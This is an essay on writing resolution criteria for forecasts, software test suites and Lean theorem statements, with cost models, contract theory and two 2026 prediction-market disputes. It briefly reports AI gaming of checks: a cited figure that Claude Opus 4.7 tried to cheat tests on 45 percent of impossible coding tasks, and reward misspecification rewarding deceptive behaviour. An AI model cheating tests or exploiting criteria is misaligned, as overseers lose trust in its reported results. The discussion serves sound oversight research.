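# Writing resolution criteria without expertise: forecasts, test suites and theorem statements

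## Settling an answer by its outcome, and what must be written first

Outcome resolution means using a later observable result to settle whether an answer was right, without asking an expert to judge the answer itself. A forecaster gives a 70 percent chance that a bill will become law this year, and on December 31 anyone can look up whether it did. A programmer submits a bug fix, and someone runs a set of tests to see whether the software now works. A mathematician submits a proof to a program that checks every logical step. In each case, someone who doesn't know politics, programming or mathematics can learn whether the answer held up.

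To settle an answer by its outcome, someone must first write a resolution criterion, which fixes before the result exists which results count as yes, which as no and which as neither. In software and mathematics, the criterion is code. It is an open question whether writing it requires the expertise that the outcome was meant to replace. The answer matters most to people who rely on outcomes because they lack expertise.

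### Why wait for the outcome

We usually check an expert by asking another expert, but this works badly when the answer comes from an AI system that knows more, or works faster, than anyone available to check it. Forecasting reached this point during 2026. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster writing in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) estimated that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the forecaster a week. For one tournament question, an AI agent read election results in Amharic from files of Ethiopia's election board. Checking that reasoning would require a week of work and a knowledge of Amharic, but scoring the forecast requires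 only its probability and the result.

A starker case in mathematics is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human can digest, as the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explained. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quoted Alpöge as writing that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. The organisations behind Lean, the language the proof is written in, certified it as correct a day after its release.

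Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found progress on it in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using the proposed methods in production. The problem is hard partly because a reviewer's approval is a poor substitute for correctness. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that training a system on human approval concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They contrast "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, where success can be verified, with "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Resolving answers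 by their outcome is attractive because persuasion doesn't affect the result, so two forecasts of 70 percent on the same question receive the same score however well or badly each was argued.

Settling an answer by its outcome has limits even with a perfect criterion. One outcome is weak evidence about a probability. A forecaster who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six was right to do so even if it then lands on six. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) raises this as a difficulty for training. Waiting for the outcome can also be too dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes outcome feedback as trying something, observing the result and updating, and points out that the most direct test can be the most dangerous one. For example, a patient may die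 before anyone learns that a drug has failed.

### The criterion as a reward

Developers also use outcomes to train AI systems, which gives the wording of a criterion a second effect. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained an open language model on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a market where people trade contracts on future events. The model received a question, its resolution criteria and a cutoff date. It could search the web up to three times, read pages and pull financial data, while filters removed material from after the cutoff. Then it submitted a probability *p* and earned the reward

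*r* = 1 − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 if the question resolved yes and 0 if it resolved no. A forecast of 0.2 earns 0.96 when the answer is no and 0.36 when it is yes. Suppose the true chance of a yes is *q*. The expected reward is then 1 − *q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*q* − *p*), so it peaks where *p* equals *q*, and the model does best on average by giving the true probability. For each question the training procedure generated eight attempts and made the better-scoring ones more likely.

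Training reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the actual frequency of events from 0.185 to 0.128, and reduced its search attempts per question from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 new questions, the trained model's mean squared error was 0.254, about the same as the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and no better than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by answering 50 percent every time. Afifi and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, keeping only those on which the market was still undecided.

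No human graded the model's reasoning. All the feedback came through *y*, which the criterion determined. If loose wording makes a question resolve as "no" when the event plainly happened, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.19 instead of 0.99, and training pushes the model away from a good forecast. The model would learn to predict a fault that recurs across many questions.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) open *Future-as-Label* with the slogan "Time creates free supervision". Time does supply the outcome, but the question still has to be written. In their experiment, an automated process wrote questions from news articles, and a second language model with access to later news determined what had happened. They discarded examples that this model could not resolve with high confidence, and they list bias and gaps in coverage from these automated steps among the limitations. Han, Zhang and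 colleagues (2026) run a live version in *FutureWorld*. Their system builds questions every day from 72 websites, stores a model's predictions in the evening and looks for the answers the following evening. It leaves questions without a usable answer out of the scoring, which keeps bad data away from the model but also hides the criteria that failed.

### Writing a criterion for a simple question

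Suppose two friends want to bet on whether Boston will have snow at Christmas. A first attempt might read:

> Yes if it snows in Boston on Christmas Day 2027. Otherwise no.

This names an event and a date. Now imagine that a few flakes melt on the pavement downtown while a neighbourhood further out gets a thin covering. One friend claims the money, the other refuses to pay, and both have read the sentence correctly. It has no threshold, and it gives nobody the job of measuring. A second draft supplies both:

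> Yes if the National Weather Service reports at least 1.0 inch of snowfall at Logan Airport for December 25, 2027. Otherwise no.

That ends the argument about the flakes and opens others. The service might publish 0.9 inches that night and correct it to 1.1 in January. Or the measurement might be missing, in which case "otherwise no" turns a broken instrument into a snowless day, possibly with a foot of snow outside. So the friends revise again:

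> The bet resolves Yes if the National Weather Service's daily climate report for Logan Airport gives snowfall of 1.0 inch or more for December 25, 2027. Use the figure on display at noon, Boston time, on January 5, 2028, and ignore later corrections. If there is no figure, use the one from the service's nearest station within 20 miles that has one. If no such station has one, cancel the bet.

The criterion now has five parts: an event, a threshold, a resolution source (the publication, body or program that decides the matter), a deadline, and a provision for the unexpected. The forecasting site Metaculus gives similar advice in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which tell question writers to define their terms, make sure the source will still be available at resolution, plan for edge cases and name a fallback. The guidelines also recommend a test devised by the psychologist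 Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively whether the criterion had been met. The first snow draft fails this test because a clairvoyant who saw every flake still could not settle the bet.

The third draft still doesn't mention sleet, so the weather service's definition of snowfall will decide whether it counts, and the friends may have agreed to that without knowing it. Each revision made a quarrel less likely but also moved the bet further from what they first wanted to know. Someone who wakes to deep snow left over from December 23 would call that snow at Christmas, but the bet would resolve no.

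The last line of the draft provides for annulment, which means cancelling a question because its criterion cannot settle it. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the criterion doesn't cover them. It scores neither kind of question. Metaculus likens a criterion to a legal contract and concedes that an author could rule out annulment only by anticipating every possible outcome, which even careful authors rarely manage.

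### Test suites and formal statements

A test suite is a set of programs that run a piece of software and report whether it behaves as required. Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median, the middle value of a list of numbers. A very small suite could consist of two lines:

```
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([5]) == 5
```

Each line is a small resolution criterion. It describes an event (the function runs on this list) and a threshold (the result equals this number), and the computer that runs the tests is the resolution source. A pass shows only that the function gave the right result on those two lists. Neither test covers a list of four numbers, where the usual convention is to average the two middle values, so a function that returns the larger of the two would still pass.

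In mathematics the same job falls to a formal statement, a theorem written in the language of a proof assistant, which is software that checks mechanically whether a proof establishes that theorem. Lean is the proof assistant in question here, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. A problem list at the American Institute of Mathematics includes this line:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
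```

The capitalised name refers to a definition in Mathlib, and `sorry` marks where a proof should go. Reservoir, an index of Lean software, has instructions for a tool called comparator, which works with two files. The "Challenge" file states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the "Solution" file contains a proof. Comparator checks that the proof establishes the theorem in the Challenge and not a similar one.

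The criterion for the Riemann hypothesis existed well before the answer. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that included a formal statement of the hypothesis. When Alpöge's proof appeared, two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the verifiers checked whether the problem was worded correctly, whether the code compiled, whether the theorem matched the expected one, and whether the proof was valid.

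| Part | Snow bet | Test suite | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Snowfall at the airport | The software runs on chosen inputs | Someone submits a proof of the theorem |
| Threshold | 1.0 inch | Results match the expected values | Every step passes the checker |
| Resolution source | Weather service report | The test programs, on a given set-up | Lean and Mathlib, in given versions |
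| Deadline | December 25, read on January 5 | Submission date or time limit | Often none |
| Provision for the unexpected | Backup station, then annulment | Rules for crashes and time-outs | List of permitted axioms |

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that a proof follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms it uses. A separate command lists those axioms. A complete proof should need no more than three standard ones, and a leftover `sorry` appears as an extra axiom. For high-risk settings such as prize competitions, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator, but says users must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, the comparator tool and its sandbox, and the absence of human error in the Challenge file. Running several independently written kernels, as the Riemann verifiers did, reduces the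 risk from a bug in any one of them but doesn't catch a wrong theorem in the Challenge file. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to define a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something that is not the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib does not already contain the statement, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that it corresponds to the mathematical claim.

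### Three failures and three kinds of knowledge

A criterion can fail by false acceptance, when it is met by something its author would not have counted, such as the faulty median function. Such gaps become more serious when a system gains by passing. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

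False rejection is the opposite error, in which the criterion rules out something its author would have counted. A test that demands one exact error message for an empty list will fail a correct function that words the message differently. In Lean, both errors can come from misformalization, which means that the formal statement does not express the intended mathematical one. The formal statement may be easier to prove than the intended one, so that a trivial proof passes, or it may be false where the intended one is true, so that no proof can pass.

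A criterion may also give no answer. A forecasting site then annuls the question. In software, the test program itself may crash. In Lean, a rejected proof does not show that the theorem is false, so the question stays open until someone proves the statement or its negation.

Avoiding these failures takes more than one kind of knowledge. One kind is knowledge of the question's subject. Metaculus describes a question that asked whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The question's author did not know that the feature already existed, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. Someone who followed the company closely could have prevented that.

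Language knowledge means knowing how the medium of the criterion works, whether that is contract prose, test code or Lean. Metaculus reads dates in Coordinated Universal Time unless the author specifies otherwise, so an event in Boston at 8 p.m. on December 31 falls in the next year. Knowing about the event would not reveal this. The problems can be more elaborate in Lean, where a user can redefine the natural numbers and then prove a statement that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

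Source knowledge means knowing what evidence will exist, who will publish it and when. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports an AI forecaster's estimate of the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The estimate was 7 percent for US respiratory infections, partly because the United States has no routine population-wide surveillance of colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. A virologist could define a cold perfectly and still write a question that nobody can resolve. For tests and proofs, source knowledge mostly means knowing which software versions to use. Lean and Mathlib change so often that a file that compiles on one computer may not compile on another, so the Lean community asks for proofs in a project that records the exact versions.

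These kinds of knowledge may belong to different people. A meteorologist may not know when the weather service corrects its figures, while a clerk there may. Whether a criterion "needs an expert" therefore has to be settled case by case, mainly by asking who wrote it, what they had to know, who found the fault and how, and what was needed to fix it.

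## Why writing the criterion might need the expert after all

The friends with the snow bet could find the gaps in their own drafts because most people have seen patchy snow and broken instruments. Suppose the bet were instead about whether a new drug slows kidney disease. Patients drop out of trials, laboratories measure kidney function in more than one way, and a drug may improve the laboratory figure without keeping anyone off dialysis. A kidney specialist would expect these problems, but the friends might write "Yes if the trial succeeds" without knowing what they had left out.

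The general argument is that a criterion must sort cases before any of them has happened, so its author needs some idea of which cases could happen. That idea is a large part of expertise. A specialist knows how things in the field usually turn out, how they go wrong and which differences matter. An author without this knowledge will miss cases that an expert would have covered, so an expert is still needed, but earlier, when the criterion is written.

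Writing a criterion may even require more expertise than judging an answer. A programmer who reviews the faulty median function has to notice one mistake in the code. Whoever writes the test suite has to anticipate, before seeing any code, lists with an even number of entries, empty lists, repeated values and anything else another programmer might get wrong.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that knowing the possible cases requires being an expert. Some cases are common knowledge, and others call for source knowledge, which a specialist may lack. People also learn about cases by running into them. And a criterion only has to cover enough cases that its mistakes cause less trouble than the judging it replaces. Legal scholars have studied this trade-off for decades.

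### Rules, standards and incomplete contracts

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that the difference is timing, since lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules are therefore harder to write, and standards are harder to predict and apply. Whoever sets the speed limit has to consider every driver who will use the road, including in rain and at night, whereas a judge applying the standard considers only one driver on one occasion.

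A resolution criterion is a rule in this sense, while an expert who decides whether an answer is good is applying a standard. On Kaplow's account, writing a criterion means doing the work of judgment earlier, not avoiding it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) emphasises a further drawback of doing this work early, which is that a rule's clarity becomes a liability when circumstances change quickly, because rules are hard to rewrite.

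*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies the same reasoning to business contracts. Two companies can agree on a part that weighs ten pounds or on one of "merchantable quality". The precise term takes more effort at the front end, when the companies draft the contract. The vague one leaves work for the back end, where a court must first decide what counts as evidence of quality (a "proxy", in Scott and Triantis's terms) and then whether the part had it.

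In one of their examples, the brewer Falstaff bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and agreed to pay a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel sold over six years. The royalty gave Falstaff a reason to sell less, so the contract also required it to use its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers. The companies had not needed to think of that comparison when they signed.

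Companies often choose vague contract terms even when both sides have lawyers. In a database of 24,965 contracts that Scott and Triantis searched, 17 percent contained a "best efforts" term and 53 percent the word "reasonable". Scott and Triantis argue that drafting a precise term requires thinking through every contingency in advance, while a court has to deal only with the one that occurred. They expect precise terms where the parties' private information matters more than what later events could reveal, and vague terms where the right proxy depends on what happens.

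An expert who looks back at one result may know more than the same expert trying to imagine a hundred, so bringing the expert in at the drafting stage can produce worse judgment. But Scott and Triantis point out that hindsight can be a liability when one side must perform before the uncertainty is resolved. Forecasters are always in that position. If a question asks whether a company will make "reasonable progress", they have to predict both what the company will do and how someone will later judge it.

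Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the theory to AI by comparing a contract to a reward function, the formula that scores a system in training. A complete contract specifies what should happen in every possible situation, and economists regard such contracts as routinely impossible to write. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop. Drafters fail to imagine some situations and decide that others aren't worth the effort. Some terms can't be included because no court could verify them. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect a third party with better information to fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in reward design for each of these reasons and call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are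 right, an expert's criterion will have gaps too, though perhaps fewer.

Gaps in a contract usually do little harm in ordinary life. A robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path if its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because courts and custom add implied terms to the contract and both sides know this. A forecasting site can fill gaps in a similar way if its administrators read questions sensibly. Test suites and Lean's kernel add no implied terms, so an author who writes in code has to state what an author of prose could leave to common sense.

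### What a criterion costs

Simple arithmetic shows when a criterion is worth writing. Suppose an expert charges *J* to judge one answer, so that judging *n* answers costs *nJ*. A criterion costs *W* to write and *A* to apply each time. With probability *p* it gives the wrong result, which does damage *D*. The criterion is cheaper on average when

*W* + *n*(*A* + *pD*) < *nJ*,

which is the same as

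*n* > *W* / (*J* − *A* − *pD*),

as long as *J* is larger than *A* + *pD*.

With invented figures of *J* = 100, *W* = 1,500, *A* = 2, *p* = 0.08 and *D* = 500, errors cost an average of 40 per use, and each use of the criterion saves 100 − 2 − 40 = 58. The criterion therefore breaks even at the 26th use (1,500 / 58 = 25.9). This result is sensitive to the error rate. At *p* = 0.15 the criterion breaks even at 66 uses, and above *p* = 0.196 it never does. The model is also biased toward the expert because it assumes no expert mistakes. If the expert is wrong 5 percent of the time, with the same damage per error, judging costs 125 per answer and the criterion breaks even at 19 uses when *p* is 0.08.

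We can use the same arithmetic to work out what expertise in drafting is worth. Suppose the 1,500 pays for an expert author, and a layperson would charge 300 for a criterion that goes wrong twice as often.

| Answers to settle | Expert judges each one | Layperson's criterion (*W* 300, *p* 0.16) | Expert's criterion (*W* 1,500, *p* 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,920 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,940 | 2,340 |
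| 100 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 5,700 |

The layperson's draft is the cheapest option for 20 answers, but it costs the same as the expert's at 30 and more beyond that. The expert's advantage is the reduction in errors per use, multiplied by the damage each error does and the number of uses. It is therefore small for a bet between friends and large for a test that thousands of programs must pass.

The doubled error rate is a guess, but one paper gives a reason to expect some gap. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses efforts to write principles for AI systems, including one that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project. It says many of the proposed principles would be too vague to meet the standards of legal drafting. The paper acknowledges that vagueness isn't always a mistake, but vagueness is risky when there is no court to interpret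 the text.

The calculation changes if every question needs its own criterion, as forecasting questions usually do. For a single answer, *W* would have to be below 58, which would buy very little of an expert's time. If an expert instead writes a template for 1,200 and somebody fills it in for each question at 30, each use saves 28 and the template breaks even at 43 questions. Having many people answer the same question, as in a forecasting tournament, also spreads the cost, but all their scores then depend on the same wording.

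The model so far treats errors as independent, but uses that share the same wording can all fail together. Over 100 uses, an independent error rate of 8 percent produces about eight errors and a loss of about 4,000. If there is instead an 8 percent chance that the criterion contains one defect that spoils every use, the average loss is still 4,000, but there is a 92 percent chance of losing nothing and an 8 percent chance of losing 50,000. Discovering the defect also becomes much more valuable. If someone notices it after three uses and repairs it for 500, the total loss is 2,000. If nobody notices, as can easily happen when the results go straight into training an AI system, the loss is the full 50,000.

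The criterion itself can also raise the error rate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a garage that rewards its mechanics for completed repairs, which are easy to count, and so encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. With the figures above, the criterion becomes a permanent loss if such behaviour raises the error rate from 8 percent to just 20 percent. An author who expects people or AI systems to look for loopholes therefore has to know which unlikely cases someone could bring about, as well as which cases are likely.

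### Using one expert draft many times

One reply to the argument is that although an expert must write the criterion, they have to do so only once, and thousands of people can then use the text without understanding the subject. The cost model supports this if later cases resemble those the author had in mind. Kaplow's analysis, as Scott and Triantis summarise it, has the same proviso, since a rule costs more to write when it must cover many dissimilar circumstances.

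Some evidence on reuse comes from r/AskReddit, a discussion forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) measured how often those rules left a moderation decision ambiguous. When only the rules' titles were provided, 18.2 percent of decisions were ambiguous. Adding one layer of detail reduced this to 8.8 percent, and adding another reduced it to 7.4 percent. The reduction was largest for decisions to remove a post, from 32.0 to 10.2 percent, because a removal needs a specific rule to justify it.

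So detailed wording does settle cases, and people can reuse it on a large scale. But the figures also show diminishing returns, and they measure ambiguity rather than error. A precise rule can give a clear but wrong answer. The moderators also improved the text over years of moderating, so at least some of what it covers may have come from disputes they had already seen. People could write a good criterion this way without an expert's foresight, but they would need early failures to learn from, and those failures would have to be tolerable.

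The reply gains support if old criteria keep giving accepted results on new cases without revision, and loses support if authors must keep rewriting them or if a defect stays hidden through years of heavy use. The number of uses alone is weak evidence, because a defective criterion may be used as often as a sound one.

### Naming an authority

An author who can't define something can often name someone who already has. The friends in Boston don't need to know how to measure snow, because they can use the National Weather Service's measurement. An author who does this relies on other people's expertise, and needs to know the sources more than the subject.

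But the borrowed source can fail. Scott and Triantis describe a long-term contract in which Gulf Oil and Eastern Air Lines tied the price of jet fuel to a figure for one type of crude oil published in a trade publication, Platt's Oilgram. The figure was precise and easy to check. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, the government regulated prices, and the published figure stopped following the market. The court declined to choose a replacement. Both companies' businesses depended on oil, yet they didn't provide for this in the contract. Scott and Triantis suggest that the contract could have named Platt's "or any other appropriate index", which would have invited the court to find a substitute.

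That repair brings judgment back in, since somebody must decide what is appropriate. Authorities also differ in how much judgment they must exercise. A weather service publishes its snowfall figure whether or not anyone has bet on it. A panel that meets to decide whether an answer deserves a prize has to judge the answer. Naming such a panel can work well, but the author is then relying on experts to resolve the question. The million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, relies partly on this kind of judgment.

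A mixed design keeps human judgment for the difficult cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes one for AI agents that may carry out transactions within milliseconds, too fast for a person to review each one. Drafters write clauses in advance, software checks every act against them, and acts in a class that the drafters have marked as needing human judgment go to a responsible person. The drafters still have to recognise those classes beforehand. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, advises contract drafters to stay vague if precise wording would introduce material errors or omissions, or let the other side evade the rules. To follow this advice, drafters must also know roughly where their own knowledge ends, and beginners are often bad at that.

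The best evidence for naming an authority would be a large set of questions written by people who know little about the subject and resolved by established sources, with few disputes or annulments. Sources that disappear, change their methods or gradually stop covering what the writer cared about would count against it. So would disputes over what a source's published words mean, because the writer would need the subject knowledge that the source was supposed to supply.

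### Checking a draft instead of writing one

Perhaps an expert or an AI system could draft the criterion, and the non-expert who will rely on it would only have to check it. Many things are easier to check than to produce. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku puzzle, which can take a long time to solve, although a finished grid is trivial to check. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike applies the idea to software. If a language model points out a possible bug, deciding whether it is one is much easier than finding it would have been.

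The sudoku example assumes what is in dispute. Checking a grid is trivial because the rules of sudoku already exist and everyone accepts them. A person checking a draft criterion has no such rules and must compare the text with an intention that may exist only in their head. This comparison can be as hard as writing the text.

Leike's example is closer to the problem, and it works because someone has already found the suspicious spot. A person who has never written a test can be told that the two-line suite would accept a function that gives 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and can say that this looks wrong. The concrete case turns a question about code into one about what the person wants. Confirming that no bad case remains is harder. Fixing one defect doesn't rule out others, and the checker has to search everywhere for a defect that the drafter may have deliberately hidden in one place.

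Unlike people who must accept whatever text they receive, checkers can refuse a draft they don't understand and ask for a simpler one. They can also ask for a wide margin. Someone who wants a pile of sand at least six inches high can ask for a foot and never have to measure precisely. A wide margin works when the person giving the answer controls the result, as a programmer does, but not for snowfall, which may come to 0.9 or 1.1 inches whatever anyone prefers. And a simpler draft is easier to check partly because it covers fewer cases, so later errors may offset some of the checker's gain.

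Researchers have run experiments on whether people can check specifications. A fair test would give people without subject knowledge a mixture of sound drafts and drafts with known defects, then record how many defects they catch and how many sound drafts they reject. The rejections matter because a checker who rejects everything will catch every defect. The test should also compare these people's checking with that of experts, and with the criteria they write themselves. If non-experts do well only after someone shows them the problematic case, then finding that case still needs an expert, or a machine that can do the same job.

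## Two prediction-market disputes: a halftime performance and a bitcoin sale

Prediction markets reveal problematic cases quickly because traders' payouts depend on the wording. On Kalshi, an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and on its rival Polymarket, a typical Yes share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30 percent chance. Someone else holds the matching No share, so if the criterion has a gap, Yes and No holders gain from opposite readings of it.

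Two disputes from 2026 called for different kinds of knowledge, one about what an ordinary English verb means and the other about when a listed company tells the public what it has done.

### What counted as performing

On February 8, 2026, the singer Bad Bunny headlined the Super Bowl halftime show. The rapper Cardi B joined the singers Karol G and Young Miko and the actors Jessica Alba and Pedro Pascal on the set's front porch. She danced, but The Marietta Times (2026) reported that it was unclear whether she was singing along. The law firm Steptoe describes her as mouthing lyrics without a microphone.

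Traders had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform and more than $10 million on Polymarket's, across all listed performers. More than $5 million of the Polymarket money was on Cardi B, according to Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026), while Kalshi declined to give a figure for her alone.

Kalshi's contract required the performer to appear on stage or in the broadcast, to perform, and to be either a scheduled act or a guest of another artist. The second condition, "Performs (including dancing, singing, DJ-ing, e.g.)", counted dancing as performing, but a list further down of things that did not constitute a performance included "Dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments". The newsletter post *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) reproduced both passages and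 left readers to work out which should prevail.

A commenter on that post tried to reconcile the two passages by arguing that the first defined the verb "performs" and the list defined the noun "performance", which in this case was Bad Bunny's. Cardi B therefore only had to dance during it. This reading leaves the exclusion with almost nothing to exclude. A lawyer might instead treat the specific exclusion as an exception to the general definition, so that dancing counts only if the person also sings or plays. Kalshi's own account was close to this. But resolving the contradiction this way left a second problem, because the result then depended on whether Cardi B sang, and the footage didn't show whether she was singing or only moving her lips.

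Kalshi suspended trading and invoked Rule 6.3(c) of its rulebook, which let it settle the market at the last price before the pause. Yes holders received 26 cents a share and No holders 74 cents. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) described this as essentially giving out refunds, but traders did not all get back what they had paid: someone who had bought Yes at 60 cents lost 34 cents a share, and whoever had bought the matching No at 40 cents gained 34. Millions of dollars were still changing hands more than half an hour after the show. By then everyone had seen what Cardi B did, and traders were mostly guessing how Kalshi would read its own rule, so the last price was an odd basis for settling the question.

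Polymarket's rule was much shorter. It paid Yes if Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the halftime show, and named footage of the show as the main resolution source, with a consensus of credible reporting as a supplement. It did not define "performs". At some point Polymarket added a note, headed "additional context", that a qualifying performance included "participation in the halftime show without singing". Some traders complained that the note appeared only after the show. The market first resolved to Yes, traders disputed this, and Polymarket eventually paid Yes holders the full dollar. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, attributes the different results partly to the reliance on credible reporting, since most major outlets described Cardi B as having performed.

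The vaguer rule gave an answer where the longer one did not, much as a vague contract term lets a court find suitable evidence later. But Polymarket's rule also needed the extra note, and if the traders were right about the note's timing, the company narrowed the meaning of "performs" after the result was visible.

Neither rule required expertise in music to write. Anyone who read Kalshi's two passages side by side could have seen the conflict, although spotting it in a long document takes drafting skill, which is a form of language knowledge. Someone who had worked on televised concerts might also have asked about guests who mime. Steptoe advises platforms to test their contracts against surprise appearances, partial participation and ambiguous roles on stage before trading opens. In this case the problems emerged after traders had staked their own money, and one of them filed a complaint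 with the CFTC asking for about $3,700.

Kalshi later rewrote the rule. The newer version, *PERFORM*, requires a performer to contribute "actively and perceptibly" to the music by singing, rapping, playing an instrument, DJ-ing or conducting a live band. The definition no longer includes dancing. The lists of what does and doesn't count have grown from 13 entries to 21 and now cover holograms, deepfakes and tribute acts. Cardi B's appearance would be easier to settle under this version, because singing that nobody can perceive doesn't qualify.

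Other appearances could still lead to disputes. One entry covers a guest who performs at least one full verse, chorus or "musical segment", and another covers anyone who actively performs in a medley, even partially. A guest who sings half a chorus in a headliner's medley seems to meet the second and perhaps not the first. Kalshi probably means either to be enough, but a trader with a large No position could argue otherwise. Kalshi's *VENUEPERFORMANCE* contract, on who performs at a particular venue, explicitly counts dancing, so traders can't assume that "perform" means the same thing in every Kalshi contract.

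### The sale before the deadline and the filing after it

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, held more than 843,000 bitcoin in May 2026 and hadn't disclosed a sale since December 2022. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the company would sell any by a given date. According to the rule quoted in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* (Cross, 2026), each contract resolved to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the contract's title. The primary resolution sources were information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers), with credible reporting as a backup.

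On Monday, June 1, Strategy filed a Form 8-K, the report that companies listed in the United States use for news between their regular financial reports. According to Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the company had sold 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31. The filing doesn't give the day of the sale, but its figures stop at 4 p.m. on May 31, so the sale came at least eight hours before the May contract's deadline. The Block reported the sale at 8:09 the next morning in *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026).

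| Eastern Time, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 to May 31, 4:00 p.m. | Strategy sells 32 bitcoin |
| May 31, 11:59 p.m. | Deadline in the rule |
| June 1, by 8:09 a.m. | The sale becomes public |
| June 1, 1:00 p.m. | Polymarket adds a note to the rule |
| June 3 | Final vote ends in No |

Trading was still open on June 1, and the price of Yes rose from about 10 cents to about 80. One trader bought about 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents, according to Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that also held Yes shares. Polymarket then added its note, which said that no source had confirmed a sale within the market's time frame and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price of Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Traders twice challenged a proposed result of No, and the question went to a final vote. *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No'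 outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (The Block, 2026) reports that 98.6 percent of the voting power supported No.

Cross puts the trading volume at $175.2 million and Galaxy at $301 million. The contracts for June 30 and December 31 had the same wording apart from the date, and both resolved to Yes because of the same sale. On July 3, two holders of Yes shares sued in a New York state court, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026). The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that they allege breach of contract and deceptive practices.

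The original wording favours Yes. The verb was "sells", the deadline applied to the sale, and the first source listed was the company, which confirmed the sale. Polymarket's rules for a related market, which closed on March 31, strengthen this reading. That market combined several conditions about the same company. One was that it "sells any of its Bitcoin", and another was that it "officially announces" a holding of a certain size. A third, on bankruptcy, specified that an announcement would suffice regardless of when the company actually filed. Polymarket clearly knew how to make a condition depend on an announcement, but it didn't do so in the sale condition.

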